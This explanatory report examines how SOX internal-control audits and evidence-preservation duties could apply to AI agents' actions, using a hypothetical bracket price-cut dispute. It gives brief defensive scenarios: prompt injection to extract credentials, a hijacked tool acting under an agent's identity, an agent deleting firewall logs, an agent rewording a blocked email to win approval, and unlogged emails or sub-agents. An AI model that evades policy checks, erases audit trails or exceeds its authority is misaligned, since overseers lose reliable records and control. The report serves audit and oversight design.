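# Internal controls and record retention for the actions of AI agents

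## AI agents, their records and the two legal models

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit software, update records and buy goods. When an action goes wrong, or is alleged to have gone wrong, the company has to show what the agent did and on whose authority, often months later and to people who have no reason to take its word. Accountants and litigators faced the same problem long before agents existed, and US law has a set of rules for each. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires listed companies to run and assess controls over their financial reporting, and requires the larger ones to have an outside auditor examine those controls. Separately, anyone who expects a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. Both sets of rules were developed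 for people and documents, so it is unclear how well they fit software that acts on its own.

### One action, from instruction to effect

A hypothetical manufacturer buys metal brackets at $10.00 each under a long-running contract. Its purchasing policy lets an AI agent change a contract price by up to 5 per cent; a larger change needs a human buyer's approval. One evening a purchasing manager tells the agent to bring the bracket contract into line with the market and reorder for the next quarter. Overnight the agent lowers the price in the contract system to $9.20, emails the new terms to the supplier and orders 50,000 brackets. The supplier delivers them. Six months later it sues for $40,000, the difference between the two prices on the order, and says it never agreed to the cut.

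The AI model cannot itself touch a contract. It takes in text and returns text, and the software around it turns some of that text into commands. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this surrounding software the harness. It contains the connections to tools, the permissions, the memory and any checks, and it determines whether a command from the model runs at all. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of recommended practice by engineers at OpenAI, Okta, Amazon's cloud business and other firms, divide an agent's work into six steps. For the brackets they look like this:

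| Step | The bracket purchase | Traces it may leave | Who may hold them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Instruction | The manager asks for a market price and a reorder | The message, the sender's login, the time | The company |
| 2. Context | The harness sends the model the instruction, the contract, market prices and a list of tools | The full prompt, with any standing instructions and retrieved documents | The company; the model provider, if it stores prompts |
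| 3. Model output | The model returns a request to set the price at $9.20 | The output, any written reasoning, the model version | The company; the model provider, if it stores outputs |
| 4. Tool call | The harness sends the request to the contract system with the agent's credentials | The call and its details, the decision to allow it, any human approval | The company; the operator of the contract system |
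| 5. Result | The contract system changes the price and returns a confirmation | The change history, the confirmation | The operator of the contract system; the company |
| 6. Reply | The agent reports to the manager in the morning | The summary | The company |

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task ends. The bracket job needs at least three rounds, one each for the price, the email and the order, and the email leaves another copy with the supplier. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping credentials away from the model altogether, because an attacker who plants instructions in an email or web page (prompt injection) could otherwise get the model to disclose them. At step 4, the harness therefore sends the contract system the agent's identity. It also sends the manager's identity, but only if the company has set up the credentials to include it.

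An agent log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outputs, with their times. The company running the agent usually writes this log and can often change it. An outsider will put more weight on an independent record, which is a record of the same action written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. The supplier's copy of the email qualifies, although the supplier has its own interest in the case. The contract system's change history qualifies only if the purchasing team has no administrator rights over it.

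*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what an investigator would need after an agent causes harm. Besides activity logs, it lists system documentation (such as which model version was running and what had recently changed in the harness) and information about the tools, including the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. If the agent read market prices on a website, those prices will have changed six months later, so only a stored copy can show what text the model received.

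The model provider's copy may not last that long. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under the 30-day default, the provider would have deleted its copy of the bracket night about five months before the supplier sued. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. Their own logs may be the only full account of steps 2 and 3.

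The company may not hold all the other records either. The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that tools may operate outside the boundary that a company monitors, and that agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents without their operators seeing it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats missing logs as normal in such systems. People paste an agent's output into reports and ticketing systems that drop the technical details, and when several vendors are involved, each may have only its own part of the trace.

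### Four questions for the lawsuit

The supplier's claim raises four questions: what happened, who authorised it, whether it was within policy, and whether a court can believe the record. *Right to History* (2026), a computer science paper, frames the problem similarly, as knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties and verifying that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds.

The agent's morning summary is a poor source for finding out what happened because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a short report of a long task can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. The contract system's history and the sent email are better sources because they record the new price and the words the supplier received, though they don't show why the agent chose $9.20.

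Authority is harder to establish because the manager asked for a market price without naming a figure, so the company has to decide whether that broad request covers an 8 per cent cut. The log may also point to the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity, so they could mislead a reader about who made the decisions even if every entry is accurate.

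Company policy required a buyer's approval for the bracket cut, so the company must find that approval. Even if it does, the surrounding events matter. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer data and then tries to send an email. A policy check stops it, so it rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who has only the query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent was doing an ordinary task or trying to get round the rules.

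The credibility of the record depends on its integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them, and completeness means that the system recorded every relevant action. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, the log loses its integrity when an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Even an unaltered log doesn't show whether any events went unrecorded, so the company has to check completeness against other sources, such as the supplier's emails or the order book.

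### Internal control and the duty to preserve

An internal control is a procedure that gives reasonable assurance that an organisation's operations, reporting or legal compliance go as intended. It operates continuously and in advance, whether or not anyone has complained. In the brackets example, a control might be a rule in the contract system that blocks any price change above 5 per cent without a buyer's approval, or a weekly comparison of changed prices with approvals by someone who does not run the agent. SOX regulates one type, internal control over financial reporting (ICFR).

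The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. The party usually responds with a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend deletion of potentially relevant material. In US procedure, the digital part of that material is called electronically stored information (ESI), which includes emails and database entries and would include agent logs. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of the duty is called spoliation. It may lead to an adverse inference, a presumption or instruction to the jury that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. The duty applies to whatever records exist when it begins, so it does not help a manufacturer whose agent never logged the approval.

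SOX came out of two accounting frauds. Enron, a Houston energy company, hid billions of dollars of debt from investors and went bankrupt in late 2001. As it failed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, shredded Enron papers. In June 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, the second-largest US long-distance telephone company, uncovered more than $3.8 billion of fraudulent entries, and the overstatement of assets eventually exceeded $11 billion. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. It made executives personally responsible for their companies' reports, put management's controls under scrutiny, and created a board to oversee auditors, who had previously regulated themselves. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents* notes that Congress also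 tried to make improper document destruction easier to prosecute, so SOX covers the preservation of records as well as internal controls.

These models are attractive for agents because the bracket supplier has to rely on logs that the manufacturer keeps, just as Enron's investors had to rely on books that Enron's managers kept. Much of the advice on agents already resembles accounting control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separation of duties, human approval for high-stakes actions, and a register of agents that staff periodically reconcile with the agents actually running. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store full logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary, which is similar to a litigation hold.

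There is also some evidence of a gap that such models could fill. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. The role of tools in carrying out actions was clear in 40 documents, and monitoring traces were clear in 37. The independence of whoever checks the work was clear in 4, and a means of recovery in 2. These counts suggest that builders have written far more about leaving traces than about having someone independent judge those traces. They do not measure how many companies lack these safeguards, because Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail and could see only what builders had published.

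ICFR is an imperfect fit in at least one respect, because it aims at material errors in the accounts. Its most serious category of failure, the material weakness, is a control failing that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A disputed $40,000 would normally be far too small to be material at a large company, even though the supplier's whole case is about that sum.

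### Recording, controlling, attesting and preserving

A company that says it keeps audit logs of its agents has told outsiders only about recording. Controlling, attesting and preserving are separate acts, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

Recording an action creates an account of it, while controlling it means stopping it or catching it soon enough to put it right. A flawless log of an 8 per cent price cut does not prevent the cut. Recording and control are easy to confuse because the same software can do both. Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint that intercepts an agent's email, tests it against policy, asks for human approval where the rules require it, and writes a signed record of the outcome. But they also discuss two research tools, AgentSpec and AGrail, that restrict an agent's actions as it works and keep no durable record. With such a tool, the manufacturer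 might have obeyed its own policy on the night but been unable to prove it.

An attestation here is an independent practitioner's formal opinion on a company's controls, while a certification is a signed statement by the company's own executives about its reports and controls. Both differ from an agent checking its own work, which Shi and DiFranzo single out as a risk because the system that acted may also produce the explanation and the validation. An attestation on controls would not settle the bracket dispute. If an auditor had found that the price-approval rule worked well over a year, the court would have a reason to trust the manufacturer's system, but the auditor might never have looked at the order in question.

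Preserving records means keeping existing ones available for a dispute, and companies often confuse it with following a retention policy. A retention period is how long a law or policy requires a company to keep a record, whether or not there is a dispute, and many policies call for deletion once it ends. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* recounts how Andersen officials directed employees to follow the firm's retention policy, which required them to destroy documents, when the firm knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission was about to investigate. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's criminal conviction in 2005, but the law firm Perkins Coie, in *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen*, still advised companies to stop destroying documents whenever litigation appears likely, even documents due for destruction under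 their policies. Agent logs can be lost without any such instruction to employees, because a system that deletes entries after 90 days will keep deleting them after the supplier's first complaint unless someone switches the deletion off.

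## How controls over financial reporting are tested and signed off

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US listed company certify its financial reports four times a year, three quarterly and one annual. Management also assesses the company's controls each year, and an outside auditor gives an opinion. The certifications, the assessment and the opinion cover different things and rest on different evidence.

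### What executives, managers and auditors sign

Section 302 of SOX requires both officers to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls. They confirm that they have told the auditor and the audit committee (the directors who oversee financial reporting) about serious control failings, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. Because the two officers can't check thousands of transactions themselves, many companies first have divisional managers sign similar statements to them.

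Section 906 adds a shorter certification backed by criminal law. The officers state that the report meets the legal reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful. The offence depends on what the officer knew, so an honest officer whose subordinates hid a fraud is not guilty.

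Under section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management must state each year whether internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) was effective on the last day of the financial year. Management cannot conclude that ICFR was effective if there is even one material weakness. Management must do its own assessment, and the auditor must obtain a written statement from management that it did not rely on the auditor's tests.

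Section 404(b) requires the auditor to attest to management's assessment, but in practice the auditor tests the controls and gives a separate opinion on whether they are effective. The same firm audits the financial statements and plans the two audits together. If the auditor finds that the executives' section 302 certification is wrong about recent changes in controls, and the company will not correct it, the auditor must explain the problem in its report.

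All listed companies owe the management assessment, although a newly listed one may skip it in its first annual report. Many never need the auditor's opinion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study for Congress, sets out the exemptions as they stood in June 2025. They turn mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold:

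- A company with a float below $75 million is exempt.
- So is a company with a float between $75 million and $700 million, if its annual revenue is under $100 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added this test in 2020 with firms such as biotechnology developers in mind, which can be worth a lot for years before they sell anything.
- An "emerging growth company", with revenue under $1.235 billion, is exempt for up to five years if it meets certain other criteria.

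In 2026 the SEC proposed exempting more companies. Under the existing rules, investors in small companies already often have only management's assurance that the controls work.

### The COSO framework

Managers need criteria for judging whether their controls are effective, and nearly all US companies use *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Five American accounting and finance associations formed COSO in 1985 to sponsor an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. COSO published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The revised version has five components, divided into 17 principles.

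| Component | Principles, in brief | What it might mean in a purchasing department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control environment | 1. Commitment to integrity. 2. A board that oversees controls independently of management. 3. Clear structure and authority. 4. Competent people. 5. Accountability | Buyers know their spending limits, and managers discipline those who ignore them |
| Risk assessment | 6. Clear objectives. 7. Analysis of risks. 8. Attention to fraud. 9. Attention to major changes | Finance staff consider how someone could get a false invoice paid |
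| Control activities | 10. Controls that reduce the risks. 11. General controls over technology. 12. Policies and procedures that put controls into practice | A clerk checks each invoice before payment |
| Information and communication | 13. Good-quality information. 14. Communication inside the company. 15. Communication with outsiders | Warehouse records reach the clerk promptly, and suppliers know where to report errors |
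| Monitoring | 16. Continuing or separate evaluations. 17. Prompt reporting of deficiencies to people who can fix them | Internal auditors recheck a batch of paid invoices each quarter |

Under the framework, controls are effective only if every component and every relevant principle is present and functioning, and the components work together. A company with excellent invoice checks could fail because its board never questions the chief executive. The framework does not prescribe particular checks, so two companies can satisfy it with different controls. Whether a principle is "functioning" is often a matter of judgement.

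COSO's framework owes much of its dominance to the SEC's rules, which require management to use a recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including wide public comment. When the rules came in, COSO's was the obvious candidate in the United States. The auditor must use the same framework as management. SOX created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors, and the board's standard for these audits, *AS 2201*, gives Britain's Turnbull guidance as another suitable framework, but the sample wording in its model audit report names COSO. COSO's framework also covers operations and legal compliance, which SOX audits leave out. In 2026, COSO published guidance on applying the framework to generative AI.

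### From the accounts down to the controls

The PCAOB adopted its first standard for control audits in 2004. In 2007 it replaced that standard with what is now AS 2201, partly to drop procedures it considered unnecessary, according to GAO. The auditor now works from the top down and tests only controls that matter to the accounts as a whole.

The auditor starts with the financial statements and company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight and the procedure for closing the books. The auditor then identifies the significant accounts, meaning those that could reasonably contain a material misstatement if there were no controls. For each account, the auditor considers which assertions could be wrong. A company that records a debt to a supplier, for instance, asserts that the debt exists, that the amount is right, that the company owes it, and that it appears properly in the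 statements. The company also asserts that its total for such debts is complete.

Next the auditor asks "what could go wrong?" and usually follows a transaction from its origin to the ledger, using the same documents and systems as the company's staff. This walkthrough shows where an error could enter and which controls would catch it. The auditor tests enough of those controls to cover the risk and can skip duplicates. Controls whose failure could not lead to a material misstatement don't need testing. The bracket manufacturer's price-approval rule might be one of these.

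Each selected control is then tested for design and operation. The test of design checks whether the control would prevent or detect a material error if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. The test of operation checks whether such people did carry it out as prescribed. The PCAOB ranks testing methods by how much evidence they usually yield, from least to most: questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Questioning staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective, and neither is a year without errors in the accounts, since the company may have been lucky.

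### A three-way match, from risk to conclusion

Suppose people do all the buying at the bracket manufacturer. It receives 24,000 supplier invoices a year, worth $300 million, and its auditor treats errors of $5 million or more as material. The company might record and pay for goods that never arrived, or pay the wrong price. Its accounts could then show debts to suppliers that do not exist or are the wrong amount.

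The control is a three-way match, in which a clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice before payment. In one case the order is for 50,000 brackets at $10.00 each and the invoice is for $500,000, but the warehouse counted 48,000. The $20,000 difference is 4 per cent of the invoice. Company policy allows a difference of up to 2 per cent, so the clerk holds the invoice until the supplier corrects it. When the documents agree, the clerk initials them, and the payments team pays only initialled invoices. The match is useful because the documents come from different people, so a buyer who invents an order still needs someone in the warehouse to record a delivery.

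To test the design, the auditor walks one invoice through the process and looks for ways around it. For example, buyers might be able to enter deliveries themselves, or warehouse staff might copy the quantity from the order instead of counting the goods. The auditor also notices that the match cannot reveal a debt for goods that have arrived without an invoice, because the comparison starts only when an invoice arrives. This completeness risk needs a separate control, such as a month-end list of deliveries still awaiting invoices.

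To test the control's operation, the auditor draws 60 invoices at random from January to September and repeats each comparison. The number 60 is illustrative, since AS 2201 does not fix a sample size. If clerks were failing to match 5 per cent of invoices, the chance of finding no failures among 60 would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. A sample with no failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

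The auditor finds one invoice that a temporary clerk passed without a delivery record, although the goods had arrived. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, a sample of 60 would contain one failure or none about 19 per cent of the time, so the evidence is now too weak. The auditor draws another 60 and finds no more failures. At the same failure rate, a sample of 120 would contain one failure or none less than 2 per cent of the time. After asking what changed in the last quarter and testing a few later invoices, the auditor concludes that the match was operating effectively at year-end.

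That conclusion allows for quite a few mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, clerks would pass about 240 invoices a year without a proper match. Even if every one were false, at the average value of $12,500 they would total $3 million, which is below the auditor's threshold. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time.

### When software does the matching

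If accounting software performs the match, the auditor can test it with far fewer invoices. The software should pass an invoice that agrees with the order and the delivery. It should stop one with too high a price, one for more goods than were delivered, and one that duplicates an earlier invoice. A clerk may be tired or in a hurry, but a fixed program applies the same rule to each invoice, so repeating the price test 60 times would add little. People still resolve the invoices that the software stops, and the auditor samples that manual work as before.

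A test in May is evidence about November only if the program stayed the same and went on running properly. Auditors get that assurance from IT general controls, which cover the systems on which individual checks depend. They fall into three main groups:

- **Access** controls limit who can enter a system and what they can alter. Without them, a clerk might raise the tolerance from 2 to 20 per cent, pay a friend's invoice and change it back.
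- **Change management** requires someone other than the programmer to test and approve a new version before it goes live.
- **Operations** controls make sure that scheduled jobs run and that someone deals with failures. If last night's warehouse records never reached the accounting system, the software will match invoices against old data.

People perform many of these controls, so the auditor samples them. For example, the auditor might examine 25 program changes and check each one for an approval. A failed control doesn't by itself put a wrong figure in the accounts, but it weakens the evidence for every automated check on the same system.

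The PCAOB lets auditors reduce their testing of automated controls in later years through what it calls benchmarking. An auditor who has tested such a control can rely on it the next year without repeating the specific tests of its operation, provided that the general controls are tested again and remain effective, and the control itself has not changed. The method suits stable, purchased software whose source code the customer cannot change, and is less suitable for programs that staff often adjust. The auditor must also consider the tables and settings the program relies on.

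The auditor must periodically re-establish the baseline, because the business can change even when the program has not. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts, which stops working once someone starts posting credits. This reasoning assumes that the same inputs produce the same result until someone changes something. An AI agent doing the match might produce different results from the same inputs, even if its model and instructions have not changed.

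### Three grades of failure

A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time, in the normal course of their work. The control may be missing, badly designed or badly performed. How serious it is depends on how likely the company's controls are to miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be. The manufacturer's purchasing system could produce each grade:

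| Grade | Definition | Example | Who hears of it from the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiency | A failing in design or operation, as above | Staff at a depot that receives $400,000 of parts a year sign for deliveries without counting them | Management, in writing; the audit committee learns that the auditor has reported it |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Buyers at a plant with $4 million of annual purchases can also enter deliveries, so one person could invent both | The audit committee, in writing |
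| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Clerks across the company skip the match in the month-end rush; $60 million of invoices a year go through this way, with no later check | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and investors through an adverse opinion |

"Reasonable possibility" covers any likelihood that is more than remote. The grade depends on what the controls could let through, so the month-end lapse would be a material weakness even if all the invoices turned out to be genuine.

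A compensating control can reduce the severity of a deficiency. If a finance manager compared suppliers' monthly statements with the ledger closely enough to spot any error above $1 million, the skipped matches might no longer amount to a material weakness. Several modest deficiencies affecting the same account may also be material together. The PCAOB's indicators of a material weakness include fraud of any size by senior management and the correction of a material error in published accounts.

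Investors learn little about deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. Auditors must report the ones they find but do not have to look for them, so the PCAOB tells auditors not to issue a report stating that they noted none.

### What reasonable assurance leaves open

Effective controls give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. A buyer and a warehouse clerk can conspire to produce matching documents, and a senior executive can order staff to ignore a control. The auditor has to warn readers in the report that controls may miss misstatements, and that controls that work now may fail later as conditions change or compliance declines.

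The opinion also applies to a single date. If the manufacturer's match was broken in March and the company repaired it in June, the auditor can base a clean opinion as of 31 December on tests of the repaired version alone. The opinion therefore doesn't establish whether the company properly approved a payment in March. It also doesn't establish that each control works, because it covers ICFR as a whole.

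The auditor may also have done the job badly. The PCAOB (2024) reports that in about 40 per cent of the company audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had given an opinion without enough evidence to support it, up from about 29 per cent in 2020. These figures cover opinions on accounts as well as on controls, and they probably overstate the rate across all audits, since inspectors select many audits because they are risky.

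New rules take effect on 15 December 2026 for auditors who discover, after issuing a report on controls, that their own work was deficient. An amendment to AS 2201 will require them to follow the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, unless it is probable that nobody still relies on the report. A report included in a company's latest filing normally counts as one that people rely on. An auditor who lacked enough evidence must gather more or act to prevent further reliance on the opinion. The only other change to AS 2201 updates the wording of a planning paragraph, so the testing method and the grades of deficiency stay the same.

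These amendments are part of a package centred on QC 1000, a standard for how audit firms manage the quality of their work. The PCAOB (2026) relaxed QC 1000 in September, before the standard had taken effect. When a firm finds a deficiency in one audit, it will now have to consider whether its other audits have the same deficiency only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to a conclusion without enough evidence or to a wrong overall conclusion. The SEC approved the change on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

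## What a record of an agent's action must show

An auditor testing a three-way match can pull the order, delivery record and invoice for any payment and repeat the clerk's comparison. The bracket manufacturer can recheck its overnight price cut in the same way only if software recorded the details needed to do so at the time. The supplier may still reasonably ask who wrote the record and whether anything is missing from it.

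### The fields in a record

The table lists eight items that would let someone who was not there reconstruct the price change. The last column compares them with the seven minimum audit items in *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Another proposal to the IETF sets out those seven items. AIMS succeeds the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group had adopted by September 2026.

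| What to record | In the bracket purchase | AIMS minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, model and software versions | The agent's name, the exact model version, the versions of the harness and the tool definitions | An authenticated agent identifier, but no model version |
| Instruction | The manager's message and login | The person for whom the agent acts, but not the message |
| Tool and exact arguments | "Set price", with the contract number and $9.20 | The tool and the action requested, but not the arguments |
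| Data read | The contract and the market prices, as the model received them | Not listed |
| Permission relied on | The credentials, the policy version, the result of the policy check, any buyer's approval | The authorisation decision |
| Result | The old and new prices, and the contract system's confirmation or error | Not listed |
| Time | When each step happened | A timestamp |
| Shared identifier | One reference number in the agent log, the contract system and the mail server | A correlation identifier |

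AIMS also calls for two records that would help after a break-in. One is the agent's "attestation or risk state", which is technical evidence about the condition of the software rather than an auditor's opinion. The other, the last item on its list, covers later events, such as withdrawing the agent's permissions.

The missing arguments are a bigger problem for the brackets. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the seven items leave out an action's arguments, the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet the AIMS minimum by showing that the agent had permission to change a price and did so at 1.14 a.m., without showing the price. AIMS is a draft and creates no legal duty, and companies are free to log more.

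*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the resulting change as three separate fields. If the model asked for $9.50 and a fault in the harness changed it to $9.20, a log with a single "action" field would not show where the error arose. The prototype also keeps the text the approver saw. A buyer who clicked "approve" under the words "update bracket contract" may never have seen the figure.

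The permission field needs similar care because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains. The manufacturer's agent was allowed to use the contract system, but not to cut a price by 8 per cent on its own.

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries in different systems by time and guesswork. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows one way to supply an identifier for coding agents that run on engineers' laptops. Several of these agents, including Claude Code and Codex, put a session number in the settings they pass to any tool they start. In Steele's demonstration, this number is passed to the company's login service, which adds it to the credentials. Amazon's cloud service then records it in its activity log, where an administrator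 can see whether a person or an agent made a change, and in which session. The method works only as long as agents identify themselves, which Steele thinks they generally do.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A company that holds all these fields could still change them before anyone else looks. Most proposals for preventing this rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a hash.

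In a hash chain, the software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point. A toy version of H, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100. Suppose the manufacturer's log of the bracket night has three entries, and after the supplier complains, someone changes the price in the first from $9.20 to $9.50. A cut to $9.50 would have been exactly 5 per cent, so it would have needed no approval.

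| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set price to 920 cents (edited to 950) | 31 × 100 + 920 = 4,020, so **020** | 31 × 100 + 950 = 4,050, so **050** |
| 2. Send message number 417 to the supplier | 31 × 20 + 417 = 1,037, so **037** | 31 × 50 + 417 = 1,967, so **967** |
| 3. Order 50,000 brackets | 31 × 37 + 50,000 = 51,147, so **147** | 31 × 967 + 50,000 = 79,977, so **977** |

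If the editor changes the price but not the stored hashes, anyone who recalculates the first hash will get 050 instead of 020. If the editor also recalculates and replaces all three hashes, the chain is consistent again.

Digital signatures prevent some people from changing a log and recalculating its hashes without being detected. The logging software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can change the stored log but doesn't have the secret key cannot sign the new hashes. An administrator who controls the key still can, which matters in a dispute between two companies because the administrator works for one of them.

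To guard against tampering by its own staff, the company has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as the manufacturer's auditor or a public timestamping service, before the dispute begins. This is called a checkpoint. If the outsider received 147 on the night, a chain that now ends in 977 cannot be the original. A checkpoint protects only the records that exist when the hash is sent, and only from later edits, so someone who edited the price before then would escape detection. Frequent checkpoints leave less time for such edits.

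Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of each batch of log entries into one value and post it on a public blockchain. In tests on synthetic agent workloads, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties have not already agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service.

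The design also lets a company disclose one entry without revealing the rest. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. To prove that a price change belongs to a batch of 100 entries, the manufacturer would hand over that entry and about seven hashes. It would still have to keep the entry itself, because nobody can recover the text from its hash.

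These checks cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose the agent also sent the supplier a second email that night, promising a higher price next quarter, through a mail tool that the harness did not log. The three hashes are still 020, 037 and 147, the signatures verify and the checkpoint matches, because the missing email was never part of the calculation. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since their recorder protects only the events that reach it.

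### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

A manufacturer in a dispute is likely to make a broad claim, such as "a buyer approves every large price change". Zhao and colleagues ask what such a claim needs before anyone can check it. They adapt a step from accounting: before agreeing to examine a company's statement, a practitioner asks whether there are suitable criteria to judge it by and whether the evidence is obtainable. They call a claim about an agent auditable when four things are specified:

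- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

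Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, known as a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, which identifies the exact file.

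Three records bear on the claim, each with a different writer. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery. The example is constructed, with no real agent behind it, and the evidence gets more awkward as it goes on:

| Evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's settings include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
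| For one email, the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
| For a second email, the agent's chat window recorded a click to confirm; the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
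| For a third email, the agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | This email is undecidable, because a grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log passes every check and shows three emails; the gateway shows four from the same account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The click in the chat window does not prove approval because the agent's own software recorded it. AIMS likewise states that such confirmations are not authorisation by themselves and must be tied to a grant from the server. The user may have intended to send the email, but the firm cannot prove approval in the way its own policy requires.

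An auditor who reported a violation because the server log was lost would be mistaking a missing record for a missing approval. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

The manufacturer could restate its claim to say that, under version 6 of the purchasing policy, a buyer approved each contract price change above 5 per cent that the agent made between January and March, and that each approval named the contract and the new price. The main records would be the contract system's history and a separate approval log. If the approval log is complete and has no entry for the brackets, the 8 per cent price cut contradicts the claim. That would not decide the lawsuit, because breaking an internal policy is different from breaching a contract.

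### One log, two histories

Zhao and colleagues argue that agents make three ordinary audit conditions harder to meet. They prove that if any one of these conditions is not met, no reliable rule can find a claim supported. The proofs all use the same idea. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, each with a valid grant. Those may have been the only emails, or the agent may have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a rule that is never wrong can only answer "undecidable".

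The first condition is coverage, which requires evidence that would reveal an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. Auditors similarly check suppliers' statements for debts missing from the ledger.

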